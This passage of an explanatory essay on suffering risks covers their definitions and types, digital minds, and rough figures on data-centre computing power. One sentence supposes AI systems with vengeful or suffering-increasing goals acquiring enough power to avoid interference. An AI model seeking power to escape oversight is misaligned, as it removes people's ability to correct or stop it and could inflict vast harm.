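# How advanced technology could enable large-scale suffering, and what this implies for long-run risk

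## What a suffering risk is

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. The term is used in a small literature on the long-term future, much of it by people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Much of the wider discussion has been about the risk of human extinction. People who write about s-risks worry about a different outcome, in which humanity, or something it has built, survives and becomes very powerful, and enormous numbers of beings suffer as a result.

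Suffering on the scale of an s-risk has never occurred, and the nearest precedents, such as factory farming, are far smaller. The case for taking s-risks seriously therefore rests on what future agents could do with better technology, what might lead them to cause or tolerate suffering, and what might stop them. How strong this case looks depends partly on how s-risks are defined, and the definitions in use differ slightly.

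### How the definitions differ

In *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, Daniel (2017) said the suffering must be severe, on a cosmic scale, and "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Baumann (2017) makes the same comparison in an FAQ for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group. A footnote in *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) instead sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above *current* suffering. That is probably a lower threshold, since Earth's past includes hundreds of millions of years of animal life, but factory farming meets neither.

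The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016, as last edited in 2019) defines an s-risk as the risk of an event that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large compared with expected future suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni explains the terms in the center's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023). Expected suffering is the average across all possible futures, weighted by probability. The average includes only "action-relevant" suffering, which is suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. It excludes, for example, suffering in a galaxy that such life can never influence.

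The same future can count as an s-risk under one definition but not the other. A flourishing civilisation spread over millions of galaxies might contain more severe illness than Earth has had in its whole history, even if such illness were extremely rare, because so many people would live in it. By Daniel's wording, that future realises an s-risk, which seems an odd label because most people would be glad to see it. By Althaus and Gloor's wording, it may well not, if much worse futures are likely enough that the average across possible futures contains far more suffering.

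The forward-looking definition also has an odd result: an event may stop being an s-risk because a different catastrophe comes to seem more likely, even though nothing about the event itself has changed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe involving 1,000 units of suffering, and ignores smaller risks. Expected future suffering is then 10 units, so an event that would cause 5 units is large by comparison. If the researcher comes to think that the catastrophe has a 50% chance, expected suffering rises to 500 units, and the 5 units from the same event are only 1% of the total.

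The comparison with Earth's past is easier to apply because it doesn't require an estimate of everything else the future might hold. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post, gives this comparison as the typical definition, though a later note in the post says the newer wording is preferable. The choice of definition makes little difference for most of the scenarios people discuss, since the suffering in them is meant to be vast by any standard.

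### Scope and severity

The concept of s-risks grew out of that of existential risks. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He also sorted risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals a risk would affect, from one person up to everyone alive and all later generations. Severity is how bad the outcome would be for each of them. A fatal car crash, for example, has personal scope and terminal severity.

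Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a simplified version of the grid with a third level of severity:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Hellish conditions for everyone |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Prolonged torture, then death |

Bostrom's 2013 chart also has a hellish level, but Sotala and Gloor point out that he placed no concrete outcome there, which leaves extinction as the worst entry. They begin their case for filling this gap with individuals, citing a survey of hospital patients with severe illness. Most of the patients rated some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. As Sotala and Gloor acknowledge, the patients were judging conditions they might face, and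 people may misjudge what they have not lived through. Voluntary euthanasia is closer to direct evidence, since people already living with such conditions have chosen it. Extending the point from a person to a civilisation is an analogy, which makes the top right-hand corner of the grid intelligible but doesn't show whether any outcome will ever belong there.

Daniel defines s-risks as the worst possible risks in both scope and severity, and extends the scope to all sentient life in the universe. He cautions that such a risk can still be so improbable, or so hard to prevent, that effort is better spent elsewhere.

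An outcome can be this bad without affecting everybody. Sotala and Gloor score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and non-existence as 0, and distinguish three cases. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational* net suffering outcome, this is true of all the lives that will ever exist, so things never improve enough to make up for the suffering. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction accounts for many times all the suffering in Earth's history. A small world could therefore have a negative sum with far less than an astronomical amount of suffering, while a huge world could contain an astronomical amount even if most of its inhabitants were happy.

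### S-risks and existential risks

Althaus and Gloor use a case of the second kind to show that an s-risk need not be an existential risk. Suppose a future already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event would create 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That number has no precedent on Earth, but it is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The event would not cause extinction, and it would be strange to say that it drastically curtailed the potential of a civilisation with 10³⁵ happy members. Althaus and Gloor accept that it would do so only in the weak sense that the 10²⁵ could have been happy too.

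The example fits the older definition better than the essay's current one. Whether 10²⁵ unhappy beings are significant relative to expected future suffering depends on how much suffering other possible futures contain and how likely they are, which the example doesn't include.

S-risks and existential risks overlap, and Baumann gives an example of each combination. An uncontrolled AI could be both. An empty universe would realise an existential risk but no s-risk. A thriving civilisation whose computers depend on "suffering subroutines", component programs that can themselves suffer, would realise an s-risk but perhaps no existential risk. A utopia would realise neither.

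Some writers nevertheless treat s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and Daniel introduced them that way before qualifying the claim. Whether s-risks belong there depends on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition. Daniel considers a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Two people could agree on all the facts about this universe and still disagree about whether humanity had fulfilled its potential. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering can say that it had, in which case an s-risk has come about without an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks a future is only worth having if it is free of severe suffering will say that the potential was lost, and on that view every s-risk is also an existential risk.

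### Three types

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about:

- Incidental s-risks are those in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal.
- Agential s-risks are those in which some agent causes the suffering on purpose, as an end or as a means.
- Natural s-risks are those in which suffering occurs on an astronomical scale without any powerful agent being involved.

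Incidental and agential suffering differ in what the agent intends. A researcher whose experiments happen to hurt their subjects causes incidental suffering. Someone who hurts a captive to make an opponent give way causes agential suffering, even if they take no pleasure in it. The typical example of natural suffering is the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals live with. Such suffering would be a natural s-risk if it were common on many planets, but Baumann would call it incidental if people spread it by settling other planets.

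Baumann thinks natural s-risks are the least worrying of the three kinds, because nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. His examples of all three kinds are informed guesses. He thinks that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, and that the rest would come from developments no one can yet imagine, just as no medieval scholar could have imagined the atomic bomb.

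### Digital minds and very large populations

Many of the scenarios involve digital minds, which run on computers. These could be emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular brains, or AI systems that don't copy any brain. Philosophers dispute whether either could feel anything. Daniel said in a talk that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. Baumann lists several theories of consciousness that he thinks also allow for it, including global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information throughout a mind. DiGiovanni is more cautious, saying that digital minds might be able to suffer according to some theories, depending on how they are built, and that this position is philosophically controversial.

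Baumann supports the possibility with a thought experiment in which chips replace the neurons in a living brain one at a time, each doing exactly the same job as the neuron it replaces, until no biological neurons remain. If the finished brain feels nothing, sentience must have disappeared along the way, but it is hard to say at which replacement, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects a sharp cut-off. But sentience might fade gradually, and people who think feeling depends on living tissue will say that it does. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only machines that reproduce the workings of a brain neuron by neuron. It gives little reason to think that software of a quite different design would feel anything, and suffering subroutines might be software of that kind.

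Baumann argues that being unable to rule out sentience in digital minds is enough to warrant moral concern. Some s-risks, such as spreading wild animals to other planets, do not depend on digital sentience.

Writers on the long-term future think very large populations are possible because there is so much time and room ahead. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, note that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as the typical mammalian species, and that Earth may stay habitable for humans for another billion years. Space settlement would add room. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, points out that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's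 energy, and that a civilisation that harvested more could run vastly more computation. If one in a million of the 10²⁵ minds around a single star suffered severely, there would be 10¹⁹ sufferers, more than a billion times the number of people alive today. These figures are estimates of capacity, not forecasts. A figure like 10²⁵ is also plausible only for minds that run on computers, so the larger totals of sufferers depend on whether such minds could feel.

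### From Tomasik's essays to the present organisations

The idea of suffering risks took shape in an essay that Brian Tomasik, then a software engineer at Microsoft, first wrote in December 2011 and revised until 2019. The essay already listed the spread of wild animals, simulations containing sentient beings, suffering subroutines, and possibilities that nobody has thought of. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term suffering risk.

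Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, and it became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Brian Tomasik*. Most of the early definitions came from the institute. Althaus and Gloor's essay appeared in 2016. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor published their paper in the journal *Informatica*, and Daniel gave his talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. At the time, Daniel knew of no effective altruism organisation besides the institute that focused explicitly on s-risks.

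Baumann now counts two groups working directly on suffering risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, and adds that others contribute indirectly, for example by arguing for moral concern for all sentient beings. The Center for Reducing Suffering works on political institutions and on suffering-focused ethics, the family of moral views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk has narrowed its attention to AI. Its *Research* page gives its goal as addressing worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI, and lists 140 works dated from 2009 to 2026.

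## The argument from capability to risk

The usual argument for taking s-risks seriously has four premises:

1. Technology will keep advancing, unless extinction or the collapse of civilisation stops it.
2. Advanced enough technology will make vast suffering feasible.
3. Some agent may have a reason to cause that suffering, or to accept it as the price of something else.
4. That agent may control enough resources to bring it about, and nobody may stop them.

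The conclusion is that the risk of vast suffering is not negligible.

Baumann's introduction to s-risks (2017) relies on three assumptions. The first is that technological progress is unlikely to halt soon, so space settlement will probably become feasible. The second is that advanced technology will "make it easier to create unprecedented amounts of suffering, intentionally or not". The third is that people in power may not care enough about the suffering of weaker beings. In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann (2019) examines conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe. He calls the capacity to create astronomical suffering the "simplest risk factor" and writes that some technologies "might make it far easier to instantiate a lot of suffering".

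Neither version separates motive from the power to act on it, because Baumann's 2017 assumption is already about people in power. DiGiovanni separates them in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, where he says that AI systems with vengeful goals, or a goal of increasing suffering, could cause an s-risk if they acquired enough power to avoid interference.

The premise about continued progress is probably the easiest to accept. Baumann thinks extinction or collapse is possible but not highly likely, and he considers a published figure of 19% too high. The premise also doesn't depend on the order of inventions. Baumann argues that the period that matters for s-risks comes after technology has matured, when every possible technology exists. The order matters more for extinction risks, since a dangerous invention may arrive before the defence against it. The order could still affect s-risks indirectly,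 by affecting who holds power when technology matures.

A technology can be feasible without being used. Space travel is prominent in these scenarios, but Baumann notes that whether colonising space will be feasible is a separate question from whether there will be much interest in it. A civilisation that could settle other galaxies but stayed at home would have far less room for suffering than one that settled them.

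### From "may" to "not negligible"

The premises about motive and power are only claims about what may happen. A chain of such claims shows that the conclusion is possible, which is weaker than showing that the risk is "not negligible". As an illustration, if each of the four premises has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that all four are true is one in 10,000.

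Baumann answers that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, including ways nobody has imagined, so the chance that at least one occurs could be much higher than the chance of any particular one. With twenty independent routes, each with a one in a thousand chance, the combined chance would be about 2%. But the routes aren't fully independent. All those that need advanced technology would fail if technological progress stopped, and many would fail if future people cared a great deal about suffering. Treating the routes as independent therefore overstates the total.

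How small a probability counts as negligible also depends on how one weighs small chances of enormous harm. Rozas (2023), in a review of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, raises the problem of fanaticism. If people rank risks by probability multiplied by harm, any risk above zero can become the top priority, provided the harm is large enough. Rozas says Baumann accepts this implication, which most people find very hard to accept. But in 2017 Baumann rejected the objection about tiny probabilities without relying on this implication, arguing that the probability of s-risks isn't tiny. The problem of fanaticism arises only if he is wrong about that and an agent with both the motive and the power is extremely unlikely.

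### The giant cheesecake fallacy

People can easily mistake what advanced technology could do for what it will do. Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described this mistake in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his example, someone reasons that more intelligent beings can make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning goes "directly from capability to actuality" without considering whether the superintelligence would want to make any.

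Yudkowsky's serious examples are hopes and fears about AI. One person argues that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build one. Another argues that it could develop cures that save millions of lives, so somebody should. A third expects AI to do every job better than people and concludes that people will have nothing left to do. Each assumes, without saying so, that the AI would decide to do what it could do.

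In a commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Colin Allen takes Yudkowsky to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome from superhuman AI commits the fallacy. Yudkowsky's charge in the 2006 draft is narrower. He says the examples are fallacious when considered "in isolation without supporting argument", so someone who gives a reason to expect the motive has not committed the fallacy, even if the reason is bad.

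Baumann claims that advanced technology will make suffering easier to create, but he acknowledges in a footnote that it will make everything easier, "so this does not prove anything unless combined with motivation", and he cites the giant cheesecake fallacy. The same technology could help people abolish suffering, and he mentions cultured meat, which might replace animal farming. His argument avoids the fallacy because it also assumes that powerful people may not care enough, and it depends mostly on that assumption.

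"Motivation" has to be read broadly here, to include indifference as well as a desire for anyone to suffer. Baumann's example is factory farming. Most people don't approve of animal suffering in itself, but they want cheap and tasty food, and industry found a way to produce it that happens to involve a great deal of suffering. He concludes that technological capacity plus indifference is "already enough". More exactly, capacity was enough when combined with a motive for something else and too little concern about the side effects.

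Factory farming is good evidence that this combination can cause large-scale suffering, but weaker evidence that technology increases suffering overall. Baumann acknowledges that one could argue human expansion has reduced total animal suffering, because destroying habitats leaves fewer wild animals. He replies that this effect was incidental, so we can infer little from it about what future technology will do. But critics could make the same objection to the example of factory farming, since the suffering there was also incidental.

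An agent might also cause suffering by mistake. Yudkowsky observes that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, so it is alarming if people can be confident and wrong about what a button does. Baumann describes a similar mistake, in which people fail to recognise that artificial minds are sentient, just as many philosophers and scientists failed for thousands of years to recognise sentience in animals. People who made this mistake would not be accepting suffering in exchange for a benefit, because they wouldn't know about the suffering. To include such cases, the premise about motive has to allow for agents who act for ordinary reasons and misjudge the consequences.

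### Capability and motive can affect each other

So far the argument has treated capability and motive as separate ingredients. Yudkowsky calls this division useful but anthropomorphic, meaning that it assumes other minds are built like human ones. He suggests thinking about "optimization processes", systems that reliably steer the world towards particular outcomes. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through a strange city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will get there. On this approach, we would ask which outcomes a powerful system steers towards, without assuming that it has wants in the human sense.

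A new technology can also give people a motive to cause harm, as well as the means. Baumann says new technologies might give agents "new reasons" to create suffering, and gives detailed simulations as an example of a dangerous technology, since the simulated minds might be able to suffer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the same point about war. A weapon that greatly favours whoever strikes first gives each side a reason to attack, even if neither had one before.

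### Three readings of "whenever there is motivation"

A short version of the argument is that advanced technology would let agents create vast suffering whenever there is motivation to do so. "Whenever" is ambiguous, and the claim can mean at least three things:

- **Any motive suffices.** Once the technology exists, somebody's wish to use it will be enough to bring the suffering about.
- **Capability is necessary but not sufficient.** Without the technology, vast suffering can't happen. With it, vast suffering still needs an agent with a motive and the power to act.
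- **Capability raises the probability.** For any given level of motive, vast suffering is more likely when the technology is better.

The closest parallel to the claim that any motive suffices is in Bostrom's paper, which is about destruction. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to make nuclear bombs from common materials. The secret would eventually get out, and even if most people never used the method, a few nihilists, extortionists and curious people would be enough to destroy many cities. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

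Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe say in an *Aeon* essay, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), that for any imprudent or immoral action, some fraction of people would choose to take it. They call these people the "apocalyptic residual" and conclude that a sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is "virtually certain" to devastate civilisation.

Bostrom makes even this claim only on the assumptions that states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, that no global body can reliably solve coordination problems between states, and that people's motives remain as varied as they are now. He says that civilisation could escape devastation by changing these conditions, and he regards it as an open question whether any technology this dangerous is possible.

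Extending the argument from destruction to suffering raises another difficulty. Suffering on an astronomical scale would probably require an agent to create enormous numbers of minds and keep them running, which takes resources and, unlike an explosion, gives others time to intervene. One person with a grudge and a cheap device might be able to destroy a city, but it is much less clear that they could cause an s-risk.

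Baumann's texts support the two weaker readings. He writes that humanity could arguably create astronomical suffering only with advanced technology, which makes capability necessary, and he denies in a footnote that it is sufficient. He also calls capability a risk factor, meaning something that increases the probability or the magnitude of a risk. That is close to saying that capability raises the probability at a given level of motive, although his definition also covers factors that increase only the magnitude.

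Baumann's account of how risk factors combine supports the same conclusion. The factors are advanced capability, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, poor security against bad actors, and sharply divergent values. Baumann guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society that does well in some respects can partly compensate for failing in others. If any motive were enough to cause large-scale suffering, good institutions and widespread concern couldn't compensate.

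### A threshold model

Greater capability could raise the probability of harm even if everyone's motives stay the same. Consider a simple model, with invented numbers, in which an agent acts if a result is worth more to them than the resources needed to produce it. The result might be the suffering itself, or something else that has suffering as a side effect. One agent values the result at 1,000 units, 10 agents value it at 100, and 100 agents value it at 10.

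| Cost of acting | Who would act | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The agent who values the result at 1,000 | 1 |
| 50 | Everyone who values it at 100 or more | 11 |
| 5 | Everyone who values it at 10 or more | 111 |

When the cost of acting falls from 500 to 5, the number of agents who would act rises from 1 to 111, although nobody has become crueller or more careless. Most of the additional 110 care only slightly about the result.

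The model also separates the three readings. Capability is necessary because, if the technology doesn't exist, no amount of resources would be enough to produce the result, so nobody acts. It isn't sufficient, because nobody acts if nobody values the result at all, however few resources it takes. Assuming that capability is sufficient is the giant cheesecake fallacy. Any motive, however weak, is enough only when the result takes almost no resources to produce.

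How quickly the total rises depends on how motives are spread across the population. If only the agent with the strongest motive had any motive at all, the total would stay at 1 in every row. The total also doesn't measure suffering, since one agent with the resources of a civilisation could do more harm than 110 others with very little. Bostrom makes the related point that a weapons technology can be harder to use and still threaten civilisation if a single incident would be more destructive. "Cost" here must also include any penalty the agent expects, which other people can raise.

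In practice, the number of agents at each level can change too. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković replies to Bostrom that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people and that societies could shrink it. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the group. This hypothesis has little direct evidence behind it, and his main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in a novel by Cixin Liu. The group can grow or shrink even if the hypothesis is wrong. In the model, if half of the 100 agents with the weakest motive lost interest, a cost of 5 would bring in 61 agents instead of 111.

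### Cheaper prevention

Better technology also lowers the cost of avoiding suffering. Suppose a producer can make something for $50 by a method that causes suffering, or for $80 by a method that doesn't, and would pay up to $10 extra to avoid causing suffering. The harmless method costs $30 more, so the producer chooses the harmful one. If technology cuts both costs to a tenth, the difference falls to $3, and the producer switches to the harmless method without caring any more about suffering than before.

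This reasoning underlies a common objection, which Baumann discusses in his *S-risk FAQ*, that people care at least a little about suffering and avoiding it will become easier, so there will be less of it. Baumann thinks the argument has some merit but isn't conclusive, because people tend to choose the most economically efficient solution whether or not it involves suffering. The outcome therefore depends on which method becomes cheaper faster. In the example, if the cost of the harmful method fell to 5 but that of the harmless one only to 40, the difference would grow to 35 units and the producer would stay with the harmful method.

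Baumann considers it plausible that happiness will increase relative to suffering, but he says it is unclear whether the total amount of suffering will rise or fall, because future populations may be vastly larger.

Baumann points out that the objection doesn't apply to malicious intent or escalating conflicts. An agent who wants others to suffer has no use for a method that avoids suffering, however cheap it becomes. Better technology reduces the danger from such an agent only if it helps other people stop them. Bostrom allows for this in the case of destruction, where a period of vulnerability can end once people can afford protective technology. He also warns that such technology may not be possible for some threats, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

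## What advanced technology would make possible

How much suffering an agent could cause depends on how many beings suffer, for how long and how intensely. It also depends on how many helpers the agent needs, because helpers can refuse. Technology could raise the limits on number, duration and intensity, and reduce the need for helpers, though some of these changes are much more speculative than others.

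### The number of beings

About eight billion people are alive today, and nobody can create billions more at will. People take years to grow up, and they need food, land and care. Animal farming is the closest thing to mass creation so far. Baumann notes that industrialisation has multiplied the number of animals people raise and kill, but farmed animals also need feed, space and time to grow.

Most of these limits would not apply to software. Anyone who had a digital mind could copy it as many times as their hardware allowed. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that any program can feel.

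Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* that the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals is a basic risk factor for s-risks. Even if a fixed number of individuals had horrible and very long lives, there would be far less severe misery than if somebody could keep adding more individuals.

Some rough figures support him. If an agent made all eight billion living people suffer for 1,000 years each, the total would be 8 × 10¹² years of suffering. If one in a million of the 10²⁵ minds that might fit around a single star suffered for one year, the total would be 10¹⁹ years, more than a million times as much.

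Without digital minds, the total number of people could still become very large, but only slowly. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, uses a population of ten billion per century, with Earth staying habitable for another billion years. These figures give 10¹⁷ future people over ten million centuries.

### Settling space

Settling space would allow the population to grow beyond what a single planet can support. Baumann points out that the observable universe has more stars than Earth has grains of sand. In his 2019 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he expects civilisation to spread throughout the universe if settlement becomes technically and economically viable.

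Gottlieb, a philosopher, thinks there is probably no barrier in principle to settling space, even around other stars, and that settlement within the solar system might be feasible with current or near-future technology. Citing work by Cannon and Britt, he says building a Mars colony that could feed a million people would take at least a hundred years. That colony would hold only one person for every 8,000 now on Earth, so settlement of this kind would add little to the worst case for a long time.

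Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, compares space to Antarctica rather than the Americas because conditions on other planets are so harsh. People reached Antarctica long ago, but hardly anyone lives there. The comparison is weaker for machines, which need energy and materials but no air or soil. The largest population estimates depend on digital minds because such minds would take up less room than humans and could settle space more easily.

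Baumann worries less about space settlement than about the technological capacity to create suffering, which could also grow on Earth. He does not regard small colonies as s-risks.

### How many brains a data centre could match

A rough calculation shows how much of this capacity might already exist. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to perform tasks as well as a brain. He measured it in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a simple step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

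Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance;
- scaling up from a part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, that artificial systems can already approximate;
- using the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper bound;
- using the amount of communication within the brain as a guide, which he discusses only briefly.

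Based on modelling the mechanisms, he finds it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He describes the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without consensus.

The example data centre here is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, projected that by July 2026 the site would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Later figures fit this projection. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry lists a data centre in China at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its *AI data centers* page gives that site 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2.

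In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch counts one H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 1.1 million gives about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for Colossus 2. Dividing that by the estimates for one brain gives:

| FLOP/s needed per brain | Brains Colossus 2 could match |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 220 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 22,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 |

Treating these as numbers of possible sufferers assumes that digital minds can feel. Carlsmith's estimates are about performing tasks, and a machine might match a person at every task and feel nothing. The calculation also leaves open whether anyone has the software for such a mind, or ever will. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

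The hardware figures are also generous, because they use the chips' peak speed at a low numerical precision. Doubling the precision would roughly halve the results. Memory may also run out before processing power does. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation in which Eugene Izhikevich had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections.

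At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, it would take about 3,600 data centres like Colossus 2 to match the brains of everyone now alive. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Colossus 2 a capacity of about 946 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch finds that the record computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Electricity supply may slow this growth. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), if trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would need 9,000 megawatts and reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough to match 20 million brains by the same estimate.

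### Duration

Death limits how long a person can suffer. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts average life expectancy at 67 years, perhaps three times that of people in the Pleistocene. If people kept the death rate of a 20-year-old for life, they would live about a thousand years on average. That would require control over the biochemistry of ageing, which nobody has achieved.

A digital mind wouldn't age, and it might run faster than a brain. Daniel opened his 2017 talk with an example from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a human mind uploaded to a computer, refuses to work as a virtual butler. To make her comply, the operator speeds her up, so that she goes through many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says this exact scenario will almost certainly never happen, and that one such case would not be an s-risk, because something similar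 would have to happen to a very large population.

Carlsmith's figures suggest how much computing the example would take. Six months in five seconds is a speed-up of about three million. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at normal speed, Greta, who runs on a small egg-shaped gadget in the story, would need about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is more than Colossus 2 provides.

On the same hardware, running minds faster means running fewer of them. A data centre that could run two million minds at normal speed could instead run 2,000 minds a thousand times faster, with the same total amount of experience per day. There would be a limit to how fast any one mind could run, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

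High speed also leaves outsiders very little time to intervene. At three million times normal speed, if someone took an hour to respond, more than 300 years would pass for Greta.

Large-scale suffering also lasts only as long as its cause. Daniel imagines a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to reduce extinction risk, but it would prevent s-risks that take longer than that to unfold.

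### Intensity

A human can probably suffer only so intensely at any one moment, because the brain systems behind pain and mood have a finite range. Bostrom suggests that scientists might learn to control the brain circuitry responsible for well-being to make people happier, but the same knowledge could plausibly be used to make them feel worse. Someone designing a digital mind might not be limited to the human range.

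The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, has suggested that suffering beyond the human range may be possible. One reason to take this seriously is that evolution produced the human range. Pain had to be bad enough to make animals avoid injury, but there is no obvious reason to think this is the worst a mind could feel.

There are also good reasons for doubt. Nobody has observed suffering of this kind. There is also no agreed way to compare the intensity of suffering between very different minds, so it is unclear what "ten times worse than the worst human pain" would mean. A programmer could multiply the number that represents pain in a program by ten without making anything feel worse. Very extreme states might also break down the organisation a mind needs to feel anything.

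This is the most speculative of the four changes, but the case for s-risks doesn't depend on it. Daniel describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming, but larger in scope.

### Labour and cooperation

Doing anything on a very large scale today requires many people. A government that persecutes a population needs police, guards and officials, and factory farms need workers, suppliers and customers. Some of these people may refuse, resign or tell outsiders what is happening.

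If machines could do almost any human job, a perpetrator of large-scale suffering would still need energy and equipment, but might need only a handful of people. Surveillance could make those people easier to control. Bostrom expects it to become increasingly feasible to track where people go, whom they meet and even what goes on inside their bodies.

This is less speculative than the claims about digital suffering, because the machines would only have to be competent, not sentient. AI systems already do some skilled work, but none can yet build, supply and defend a large project without people.

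Large computing projects are also hard to hide at present. Epoch finds data centres using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. But satellite images can't show what the computers inside are doing, and Epoch notes that operators can divide one site among several users and tasks. If digital minds could suffer, outsiders might know where a data centre was without knowing that minds were suffering inside it.

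### Whether the capability will arrive

The argument requires these technologies to exist eventually, but not necessarily soon. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a general reason to expect them to exist. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

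He reasons that research priorities affect when a capability arrives more than whether it does. Even if nobody works on a technology directly, general progress may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough to develop it. People may also reach the same capability by another route.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continued. A permanent and effective worldwide ban, for example, could cause this.

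Bostrom thinks difficulty alone is a weak objection if people can break the problem into feasible steps, since they will solve it given enough time. The objection is stronger for enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and whose parts can't be tested separately. A faithful copy of a human brain might be such a system, but large data centres clearly aren't, since companies already build them.

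Bostrom also finds it implausible that technology has just reached its final level, because it has changed exceptionally fast in recent generations. Progress could stop somewhat above today's level, but he sees no law of nature that would make it stop there. He asks anyone who doubts that a technology will ever arrive whether they would still doubt it given 200 years, or 10,000.

A collapse of civilisation would probably only delay advanced technology. Every past collapse has been local, and Bostrom finds it hard to think of a global one that people would survive but never recover from. To prevent advanced technology permanently, collapses would have to recur. Their cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every new civilisation, yet never strong enough to wipe out humanity, and no civilisation could ever learn to overcome it. He expects such a cycle would eventually end.

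Extinction is a more serious possibility. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of humanity dying out within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. He warns that such figures may be too high, because people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Even a 50% chance of extinction before these technologies arrived would only halve the probability that they arrive, which isn't enough to make a serious risk negligible.

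The conjecture covers only what some possible technology could do. If software can't feel, no amount of research will produce digital minds that suffer. The conjecture is therefore a reason to expect far more computing power and automation, and perhaps space settlement, but it can't resolve the questions about digital minds on which the largest numbers depend.

### Technologies with lopsided effects

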